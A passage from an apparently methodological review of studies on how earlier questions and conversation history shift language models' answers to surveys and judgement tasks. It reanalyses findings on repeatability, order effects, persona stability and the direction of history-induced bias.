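The study's main outcome is repeatability. Each model took the test three times under each condition, and the researchers counted the items that got the same score all three times. Random answers on a five-point scale would match on 5 × (1/5)³ = 4% of items. In most comparisons the three runs differed on purpose, for example in the order or wording of the answer options. These are some of the larger and smaller changes:

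| What differed between the runs | Model | Identical answers, items alone | Identical answers, session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option order | GPT-4-Turbo | 45.0% | 90.8% |
| Option order | Gemini-1.5-Flash | 36.7% | 40.8% |
| Option wording | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 11.7% | 70.0% |
| Option wording | Llama-3.1-405B | 61.7% | 36.7% |
| Instructions | Llama-3.3-70B | 13.3% | 76.7% |
| Instructions | GPT-4-Turbo | 52.5% | 32.5% |

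In 35 comparisons, covering seven models and five kinds of variation, the session produced more identical answers in 26, fewer in eight and the same number in one. It produced more identical answers in all seven models when the option order varied.

Sandhan and colleagues attribute the gain to in-context learning, with the earlier questions and answers serving as worked examples. But consistency that comes from copying earlier answers is not evidence of a stable trait. For example, if a model answers B ("moderately accurate") to every item, and half the items for each trait are reverse-scored, its three runs match on every item, but every trait score is (4 + 2)/2 = 3, the middle of the scale.

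Copying would also make a model seem unaffected by option order in this test. Each letter keeps its meaning in all three orders, so B still means "agree" when it moves from second place to fourth. If the runs start with similar letters and the model keeps repeating them, the scores will match.

The same tendency could explain some of the falls. If a new instruction changes the first few answers and the model then repeats them, one run may be mostly Bs and another mostly Ds. Sandhan and colleagues attribute the falls mainly to small models' poor use of context. That doesn't fit Llama-3.1-405B, the largest Llama model in the study, whose answers matched exactly less often, although they did get closer together on average.

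A further test in the paper suggests that models copy their earlier answers, or at least tend to agree with statements. Models did well on 38 pairs of statements with similar meanings, such as "You take charge" and "You try to lead others", but poorly on 73 pairs of opposites, such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say". A model would produce this pattern if it gave both statements in each pair the same answer.

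More repeatable answers to individual items don't guarantee more repeatable trait scores. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the session raised the share of identical answers for four of the five kinds of variation, but lowered an index of trait-score similarity for all five.

The result may also not hold for models that reason before they answer. The researchers tried DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, but left it out of the main experiments. Its share of identical answers fell from 64% when items were asked in isolation to 14% when they were asked in a session. The researchers suggest that it switched between trying to match its earlier answers and guessing at a pattern the user might expect.

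### Shifted profiles and scripted neutral answers

The session also changed the personality profiles. Sandhan and colleagues show these changes in charts but give no table of trait scores, so the ranking of the models is more informative than the size of any one change. They examined four models in detail and ran two further tests on them.

In one test, researchers replaced every earlier answer in the transcript with C, "neither accurate nor inaccurate", which the models had chosen for only two or three of the 120 items. In the other, they put the items in random order, grouped them by trait, or cycled through the five traits.

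| Model | Change from isolated items to session | Items answered C after scripted Cs | Sensitivity to item order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | largest | 30–35 of 120 | low |
| GPT-4-Turbo | second largest | 30–35 of 120 | low |
| Llama-3.1-8B | third | all | high |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | smallest | all | high |

The two models that changed least between formats were the ones that followed the scripted answers completely. A small change between formats therefore doesn't show that a model ignores its earlier answers. If a model's own answers in the session resemble the ones it gives in isolation, following them changes little, and its dependence on earlier answers becomes visible when those answers are replaced with Cs.

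The GPT models show the opposite pattern, with a large format shift but little sensitivity to item order or to the script. The cause of the shift was therefore probably present in every order. One possible cause is that the models detected a personality test, since Salecha and colleagues found that GPT-4's scores became more socially desirable as prompts included more items.

Sandhan and colleagues conclude that the GPT models rely partly on their "intrinsic personality", while the other two answer purely from the history. There is only weak evidence for the claim about the GPT models, because answers that don't come from the script could come from the wording of the items or from a general preference for agreeing. The script also used only option C, which always had the same meaning, so the experiment can't show whether the models were copying a letter or continuing a neutral self-description.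 A second script full of Ds, and a third in which C meant "very accurate", would have helped distinguish the two.

### Does the history make role-play more accurate?

One of the paper's arguments for using sessions is that they bring a model closer to human judgments. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo took a 44-item personality test as each of 32 fictional characters, including some from *Harry Potter* and *The Big Bang Theory*. Human annotators had already rated the characters' traits.

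| | Identical answers, items alone | Identical answers, session | Error, items alone | Error, session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.8% | 51.0% | 6.94 | 6.45 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 34.6% | 48.1% | 6.67 | 6.42 |

Choosing options at random gave an error of 8.21. GPT-4-Turbo's error was 1.54 lower than that with isolated items, and a further 0.25 lower in a session. The characters' answers were considerably more repeatable in a session but only slightly more accurate. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the errors, so the gain in accuracy could be even smaller.

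### Question order in a housing survey

The affordable-housing experiment by Cai and colleagues has no single-turn control, but its random question order gives some idea of how much one attitude question affects another. Its main outcome was how much more a nearby location reduced homeowners' support than renters'.

The order of the near and far projects changed this outcome significantly in four of the eight models: Qwen 2.5 14B (a shift of 0.367 points), Mistral 7B (0.163), Gemma 3 12B (0.100) and Llama 3.1 8B. The human estimate is 0.036, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.2 points.

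Cai and colleagues caution against calling any model more sensitive to order than humans are, because they did not compare the models with people directly. A rough comparison using the published intervals puts Qwen's shift about 0.33 points, or 2.8 standard errors, above the human one. For Mistral and Gemma the difference is less than two standard errors, so people may well shift as much as those models do. Qwen's result is somewhat less convincing than the same number would be from a model chosen in advance, because Qwen had one of the largest shifts among eight models.

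Order had larger effects on the simple difference between near and far support. Averaged over all its sessions, Qwen 2.5 7B rated the nearby project only 0.03 points higher than the distant one, but this difference shifted by 0.897 points between the two orders. Half the sessions used each order, so the model must have favored the distant project by about 0.42 points in one order and the nearby project by about 0.48 points in the other. A tendency to rate whichever project comes second 0.45 points higher, or 0.45 points lower, would be enough to produce this shift.

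Another part of the study varied what came before the housing questions. Qwen 2.5 14B answered them with no earlier questions, after ten questions from the original survey, after eight true-or-false questions about affordable housing, or after both sets. Compared with no earlier questions, both sets together changed the difference between near and far support by 0.289 points. That difference was 0.644 points in the main experiment. The joint effect was not the sum of the two separate effects, so measuring each set alone would not have predicted it.

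The owner–renter difference changed by 0.133 points, which was not distinguishable from zero after correction for multiple tests. The researchers ran the same experiment on Mistral 7B, but the model gave complete answers under all four conditions for only 29 of 180 matched sets. All 29 had Democratic profiles, which was too narrow a group for the planned comparison.

### Studies that found little movement

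Newer models seem steadier in *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026). Seven models, including GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, held an 18-turn conversation with a neutral partner about a typical workday. After turns 6, 12 and 18, they completed a 12-item questionnaire about symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), scored from 0 to 36. Some had instructions to play a person with high, moderate or low symptoms, and others had no persona.

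The table adds results from a separate experiment, in which the models described a workday and completed the questionnaire without the long conversation.

| Persona | Short task | Turn 6 | Turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 14.9 | 15.3 |
| Low symptoms | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Moderate symptoms | 18.5 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| High symptoms | 29.0 | 28.2 | 28.4 |

Between turns 6 and 18, the averages rose by at most 0.4 points, about 1% of the scale. This is good evidence that twelve more turns of bland conversation barely change a questionnaire score when a persona description stays in the input throughout. It is weaker evidence about surveys, where the earlier turns are themselves questions and ratings.

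The first measurement also comes late, at turn 6. For the moderate persona, the average is 1.7 points lower at turn 6 than in the short task, and for DeepSeek V3.2 it is 3.9 points lower. The gap suggests that some of the movement may happen before turn 6, where comparing turns 6 and 18 can't detect it, although the two experiments aren't a matched session and control.

Without a persona, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose by 3.2 points and Llama 3.3 70B's fell by 2.5. The average absolute change across the seven models was 1.4 points. With at most 20 conversations per model, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.8 if the measurements at the two turns were independent. Llama's fall is roughly three standard errors from zero, so at least that change is probably real.

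Behaviour could change even when questionnaire scores stayed stable. Three of the seven models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, also rated how strongly the persona came through in each conversation, using the observer version of the questionnaire. For the high-symptom persona, their average rating fell from 17.5 to 14.0. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues note that the topic may have drifted away from situations in which symptoms would show.

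*Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (Huang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) is an older study, mostly of historical interest. It gave GPT-3.5-Turbo a 44-item Big Five test in 2,500 settings, which combined different instructions, item wordings, languages, option labels and option orders. The researchers shuffled the items every time and put 17 to 27 of them in each prompt. Across all settings, the trait scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 among people.

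Huang and colleagues did not test item order separately, so this result doesn't prove that order had no effect on GPT-3.5. The total spread includes any effect of order, which means shuffling can't have contributed a standard deviation of more than about 0.4 points. That rules out very large shifts, but one the size of those in the kidney study is still possible.

The study provides even less evidence about how a model answers an item presented alone, because every prompt contained a battery of items. If seeing about 20 items together pushes a model towards socially desirable answers, it did so in all 2,500 settings, and the scores would look stable anyway.

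Huang and colleagues also had the model write a sad, anxious, happy or calm story before the test. Its profiles stayed close to the usual ones. For this model, an emotional passage in the context shifted the profile much less than an explicit instruction to adopt a different personality.

### Closeness to human answers

Kreutner and colleagues compared all three presentations on political attitudes, using the 16 questions about warm and cold feelings towards social groups and parties. Ten open-weight models each played 7,530 respondents to an American election survey, three times per presentation, giving 10.8 million answers in total.

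The main outcome was how well the simulated answers matched the real ones. For individual respondents, the format made little difference. In seven of the ten models, the average error was smaller in the session than with single items, but the median improvement was only 0.3 points on the 100-point scale. In Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation between predicted and real answers was 0.64 in every format.

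The format mattered more for the distribution of answers within a group, such as moderate Hispanic women. Kreutner and colleagues compared the model and human distributions using the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In nine of the ten models, answers from the session were closer to the human distribution than answers to single items were.

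| Model | Single item | Session | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.7 | 14.2 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 15.2 | 13.9 | 13.7 |
| Phi-4-mini | 14.6 | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16.4 | 16.5 | 17.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.5 | 18.7 | 18.2 |

These figures don't give the format shift directly, because two sets of answers can be equally far from the human ones in different directions. They do set a lower limit on how much the distributions differ. By the triangle inequality,

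distance(session, single item) ≥ |distance(single item, human) − distance(session, human)|

The limit is 8.9 points for Llama 3.2 1B and about 0.5 for Llama 3.3 70B, and the median over the ten models is 1.4. The true differences could be much larger.

Feelings towards gays and lesbians changed most clearly. For Llama 3.3 70B, asking about all the groups in one series instead of one at a time moved the answers towards the middle of the scale, where many human answers lie, and reduced the distance from the human answers by 3.8 points. The human respondents had also answered a series of questions, so asking the model a series may reproduce something about how they used the scale. But a model that became more neutral for any other reason would also move closer to the human answers.

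The single-item prompt has a flaw that a token count can't reveal. It says that "the following questions" concern feelings towards different groups, although only one question follows. The session uses the same wording, so the wording can't explain the difference between the two formats. But it implies a series of questions even in the control, which may make the formats more alike than they would be if the control prompt referred to a single question.

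*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) compared asking the items of a 60-item Big Five test one at a time with asking them as a battery. The researchers gave GPT-4 and three small open models the Facebook posts of 125 people and asked the models to answer as each person would. They measured the error against the people's own trait scores, on a scale from 1 to 5. As a baseline, the models also took the test without any posts.

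The posts appeared to help more in the battery, where they reduced Llama 3.1 8B's error on agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68 and Mistral's on extraversion from 1.32 to 0.88. The gains were generally smaller with one item per prompt. For example, GPT-4's error on agreeableness fell from 0.69 to 0.60.

Drawing agreeableness scores at random from a typical population gave an error of 0.75. Llama's error was much worse without posts, at 1.33, and only slightly better with them, at 0.68. The posts may have done little more than correct a distortion that appears when the model fills in the whole questionnaire without information about the person, so the improvement does not show that a battery helps a model infer a person's traits. Di Cursi and colleagues found that low average errors often came from typical answers rather than from information about the individual, which a comparison of formats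 by accuracy alone can miss.

### The sizes side by side

The effect sizes in this table have different units, so they can't be ranked. Only the studies with a single-turn control compare answers in a longer questionnaire with answers to questions asked alone. The others measure how much answers vary when some survey or conversational context is always present.

| Study | Instrument | Models | Contrast | Size | True single-turn control? |
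|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandhan and colleagues | 120 Big Five items | 7, from 2024 or earlier | Items alone or in a session | Identical answers across option orders rise from 45% to 91% in GPT-4-Turbo and from 37% to 41% in Gemini-1.5-Flash | Yes |
| Kreutner and colleagues | 16 ratings of groups and parties, 0–100 | 10 open-weight | Items alone, in a session or in a battery | Median distance between session and isolated answers at least 1.4 points | Yes, but the prompt mentions other questions |
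| Di Cursi and colleagues | 60 Big Five items | GPT-4 and 3 small open models | Items alone or in a battery | Posts reduce error by up to 0.65 points in the battery; gains are generally smaller with items alone | Yes |
| Cai and colleagues | Support for two housing projects, 1–4 | 8 open-weight | Near or far project first | Owner–renter difference moves by 0.37 points in Qwen 2.5 14B and 0.04 in people | No |
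| Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues | 12 ADHD items, total 0–36 | 7, including GPT 5.1 | Turn 6 or turn 18 of a conversation | 0 to 0.4 points on average; −2.5 to +3.2 for single models without a persona | No |
| Huang and colleagues | 44 Big Five items | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2,500 settings, with shuffled items in batteries | Standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 points from all sources together | No |

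## Whether the effect grows with the length and slant of the session

Most of the comparisons so far used sessions of one fixed length, so they can't show whether 50 earlier questions shift an answer more than five do. Temkit's AMEL study varied both the length of the history and the slant of the answers in it, across 84,088 requests to 12 models.

The models answered yes or no to three questions: whether a piece of code was ready for production, whether a comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each question had 21 test items. A model judged each item alone, and also after 5, 10, 20 or 50 scripted exchanges about other items. The scripted answers were about 90% yes, about 90% no, or half and half. With ten repeats, the full design takes 8,190 requests per model, but usage limits cut the number to 1,470 and 990 for the two Gemini models.

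The outcome is a bias score. For the slanted histories, it is

bias score = P(majority answer | history) − P(majority answer | item alone)

If a model approves a comment in 4 of 10 isolated requests and in 6 of 10 after a mostly-yes history, the score is +20 percentage points. The average score across all conditions was about −5 points (d = −0.17, or about a sixth of the scores' standard deviation).

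This average is small partly because positive and negative scores cancel. In 15.3% of the combinations of model, item, slant and length, the model's most common answer differed from its most common answer in isolation. Chance can't explain most of these changes, because the isolated answers were nearly evenly split in only about 6% of combinations.

| Model | Average bias score, points | d |
|---|---|---|
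| Llama 3.2 3B | −12.9 | −0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | −12.0 | −0.34 |
| Gemini Pro | −9.4 | −0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −7.7 | −0.22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −7.4 | −0.20 |
| Gemini Flash | −7.1 | −0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −6.0 | −0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −4.1 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | −3.8 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | −1.6 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3 4B | +2.5 | +0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | +3.2 | +0.10 |

After correction for multiple tests, the shift differed significantly from zero for every model except Qwen3.5 4B and Qwen3 30B. Larger models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than smaller ones, but Gemini Pro shifted more than Gemini Flash.

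### Five turns or fifty

The score didn't grow with the length of the history. A straight line fitted to the scores falls by only 0.2 points between 5 and 50 turns. If the scores are independent, the reported p-value of 0.80 implies a 95% confidence interval for that change of about −2.0 to +1.5 points. This rules out all but small changes in the pooled average.

Pooling the histories could hide growth if longer mostly-yes and mostly-no histories pushed the scores in opposite directions. Neither kind showed a significant trend with length when analyzed separately, but the balanced histories did (p = 0.013). Temkit estimates this change at about 5 points over 45 turns and considers it too small to matter, although it is as large as the study's overall shift.

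The evidence for a plateau looks weaker in the token probabilities. In GPT-4.1 Nano, the difference between the probability of a yes after 5 turns and after 50 was borderline significant (p = 0.049 for mostly-no histories and 0.067 for mostly-yes ones), in a test with only 21 items. Llama 3.2 3B didn't show the same clean plateau at five turns.

The study has no data between zero and five turns, where the whole effect must build up. Other experiments suggest that it can start with the first exchange. In Armstrong's scripted conversations, a single earlier answer was enough to shift the next one. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. Seven of them gave lower grades, by between 0.03 and 0.71 points, when the prompt described the text as a revision and included a randomly chosen earlier score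 below 4. In the models examined more closely, adding the earlier score made a clear difference, but its exact value made little.

Temkit also tested whether the position of the slanted turns matters. GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B reviewed code after 50 turns, of which 45 were balanced and five were answered mostly no. The average score was −36 points with the five slanted turns at the start, −39 with them at the end and −38 with them spread out. Temkit concludes that five slanted turns are enough in any position. But 50 balanced turns gave −30 and −45 points in the same two models on the same items, an average of about −38. The five slanted turns apparently added nothing, so the experiment can't show whether their position matters. It therefore doesn't contradict the finding of Simhi and colleagues that the most recent turn has the strongest influence.

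### Which way the answers moved

Temkit summarises the results as a shift towards the history's majority answer. The definition of the bias score implies the opposite, because a negative score means the majority answer became less common. The summary would be right if the scores measured the change in yes answers. The table shows, in percentage points, what each reading implies.

| History | Average bias score | Change in yes answers, if scores count yes | Change in yes answers, by the definition |
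|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly yes | +4.9 | +4.9 | +4.9 |
| Balanced | −9.7 | −9.7 | unclear, as there is no majority |
| Mostly no | −10.7 | −10.7 | +10.7 |

On the first reading, yes answers are 16 points more common after a mostly-yes history than after a mostly-no one, which is assimilation. On the second reading, they are 6 points less common, which is contrast.

Some of the detailed results support the second reading. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five rude or inflammatory comments every time in isolation and approved them every time after a mostly-no history, and each of these shifts has a score of −100 points in the study. The model's code reviews also support this reading. Its average probability of a yes in isolation was 13%, so yes answers must have risen after the balanced history, because they couldn't have fallen by the 30 points that the first reading requires.

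Contrast would be unsurprising here because the scripted judgements were correct, so a mostly-no history consisted mainly of bad code, unhealthy meals or abusive comments. A borderline item may look better after those. The design changes the earlier items and answers together, so it can't separate their effects.

The direction is also uncertain for Qwen3 4B, which Temkit describes as moving against its history. Its positive score shows only that it moved the opposite way from most of the other models. Researchers can recompute the direction from the individual responses, which Temkit has published. The sizes of the shifts and the comparison of 5 turns with 50 don't depend on the sign.

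The finding that negative histories have more influence depends on using the isolated question as the starting point. On the same items, a mostly-no history moved answers 1.52 times as far from the isolated ones as a mostly-yes history did, counting only the size of the shift. But a balanced history already produces most of the apparent effect of a mostly-no one. On Temkit's own reading, going from a balanced history to a mostly-no one lowers the share of yes answers by only 1 point, while going to a mostly-yes one raises it by nearly 15.

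### Why a balanced history isn't neutral

A balanced history, with equal numbers of yes and no answers, moved later answers almost as much as a mostly-no history did. Temkit interprets this as a shift towards no, and initially suggested that earlier evaluations make a model more critical. That suggestion can't explain GPT-4.1 Nano's code reviews if the model became more willing to approve.

In the test with factual filler, described earlier, factual questions moved the answers much less than balanced judgements did, so most of the shift came from the earlier judgements and not from the length of the input. Temkit now attributes the shift mainly to the polarity of the history, but a balanced history has no overall polarity. A simpler explanation is that judging similar items changes the next judgement, whichever way the earlier ones went. For instance, a model may judge a borderline piece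 of code by comparison with the clear examples of good and bad code in the history, which could move the answer in either direction.

Other survey questions are therefore a poor choice of filler, even with equal numbers of high and low answers. Unrelated factual questions are better, but they aren't always neutral, as the remaining shift in Llama 3.2 3B shows. Even one earlier message can have an effect. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) separates the effect of having an earlier user turn from the effect of what it contains. Merely having an earlier turn significantly changed the strength of cognitive biases in all eight models, increasing it in seven and decreasing it in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

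### Unreadable answers and unfamiliar tasks

The program that read the answers could not extract a yes or no from 7.1% of them. The share was 9.7% for isolated items and between 6.3% and 7.4% after a history, so the missing answers could distort the comparison. Temkit tested this by recalculating the overall d of −0.17 under two extreme assumptions. It became −0.025 when every missing answer was filled in to reduce the effect as much as possible, and −0.32 when every one was filled in to increase it as much as possible. Neither extreme is likely, but the exact size of the effect depends on the missing answers.

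The overall d also depends on how the program reads the other answers. An earlier version recognised "no" more readily than "yes". Correcting this changed 1,643 answers from "no" to "yes" and moved the overall d from −0.14 to −0.17.

The study's tasks also limit its use to survey researchers. Judging code or a comment means evaluating it against a standard, and the study included no attitude questions or rating scales. The effect also varied by subject, with average scores of −10.6 points for code, −3.0 for comments and −2.4 for meals. But in the study by Kapetanovic and colleagues, code was the least affected of the four types of task. It would be risky to predict from either study how much answers to a questionnaire about blame will shift.

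### Drift in other long conversations

Length mattered more in some of the experiments by Geng and colleagues. Over ten rounds of one-sided persuasion, the stated positions of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed early and then levelled off, but the actions they chose kept changing. In the reading task, four models read 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens of political text. Their positions generally kept shifting as the reading got longer with two conservative texts, while any shift with two progressive texts usually came early.

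The researchers picked these four texts because they had produced observable shifts. Most models started out leaning progressive, which left more room to move in the conservative direction. A longer book extract also contains new arguments, while the fortieth rating question in a survey may add little beyond the fifth. A survey whose later questions introduce new considerations could be closer to the reading task than to AMEL.

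The AMEL results have been compared to those in *Drift No More?*, where Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift in long conversations settles at a stable level. They measured how far a model's next-token probabilities diverged from those of GPT-4.1, the reference model. In one task, two Llama 3.1 models and Qwen2 7B rewrote a passage over eight turns while the user asked for changes that conflicted with the original instructions. The divergence fluctuated but didn't keep growing.

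To test for a force that pulls the divergence D back to a stable level, the researchers fitted the line

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b·Dₜ

and took a negative b as evidence of such a force. But a negative b also appears when nothing pulls the divergence back. Suppose D is a constant plus independent noise e at each turn. The change from one turn to the next is then eₜ₊₁ − eₜ, its covariance with Dₜ is minus the variance of the noise, and b is −1. The line would explain half the variance in the changes. For Llama 3.1 70B, b was −1.05 and the line explained 49%.

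These results are therefore what one would expect if the divergence had never drifted. They are evidence against runaway growth over eight turns, but they don't show that an effect builds up and then levels off. A model can also diverge from GPT-4.1 in its wording without changing its answer to a survey question, so the study provides little independent support for AMEL's plateau.

### Shorter and interleaved sessions

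If AMEL's plateau holds for surveys, cutting a session from 50 questions to five would save tokens but leave most of the context effect. The study can't show whether using one session per scenario would reduce the effect, because each scenario has only three questions, so the context would contain at most two earlier exchanges.

Interleaving looks like a partial remedy at best. Temkit tested it in real sessions, where GPT-4.1 Nano, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3.5 4B judged all 21 items on a subject in one conversation, with their own earlier answers as the history. When the clearly good items came first and the clearly bad ones last, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the 14th item. As Temkit acknowledges, the last items would probably have received a "no" in isolation too, so the rise may not mean that earlier "no" answers led to later ones.

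Mixing the good and bad items removed the trend, but the average bias score was −11.6 points in the mixed sessions, compared with a statistically insignificant −1.5 in the sorted ones. Mixing prevented a long run of similar answers without bringing the answers back to those the models gave for each item alone.

### Where the control matters most

The shift was largest on items that the model was unsure of. Temkit measured uncertainty by the entropy of the isolated answers,

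H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the share of yes answers. H is 0 if all ten answers agree and 1 if they split evenly. The study's high-uncertainty group corresponds roughly to items with three to seven yes answers out of ten. For these items d was −0.36, compared with −0.15 for items that always got the same answer. In percentage points, the average scores were about −13 and −4.

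The study also reports a correlation of 0.47 between entropy and the absolute size of the shift. This correlation is less informative because, with ten answers per condition, chance alone would produce an average absolute difference of 18 points on an evenly split item and none on an item that always gets the same answer.

A researcher can't tell which questions the model is uncertain about just by reading them. The model gave the same answer every time in 79% of the cases that Temkit had labelled ambiguous. The ten-answer pilot recommended earlier is a better guide, and questions with split answers should get more repeats in the full control. Questions with unanimous answers still need some repeats, because those the model answered unanimously when asked in isolation made up 88% of the cases and contributed about three quarters of the total shift.
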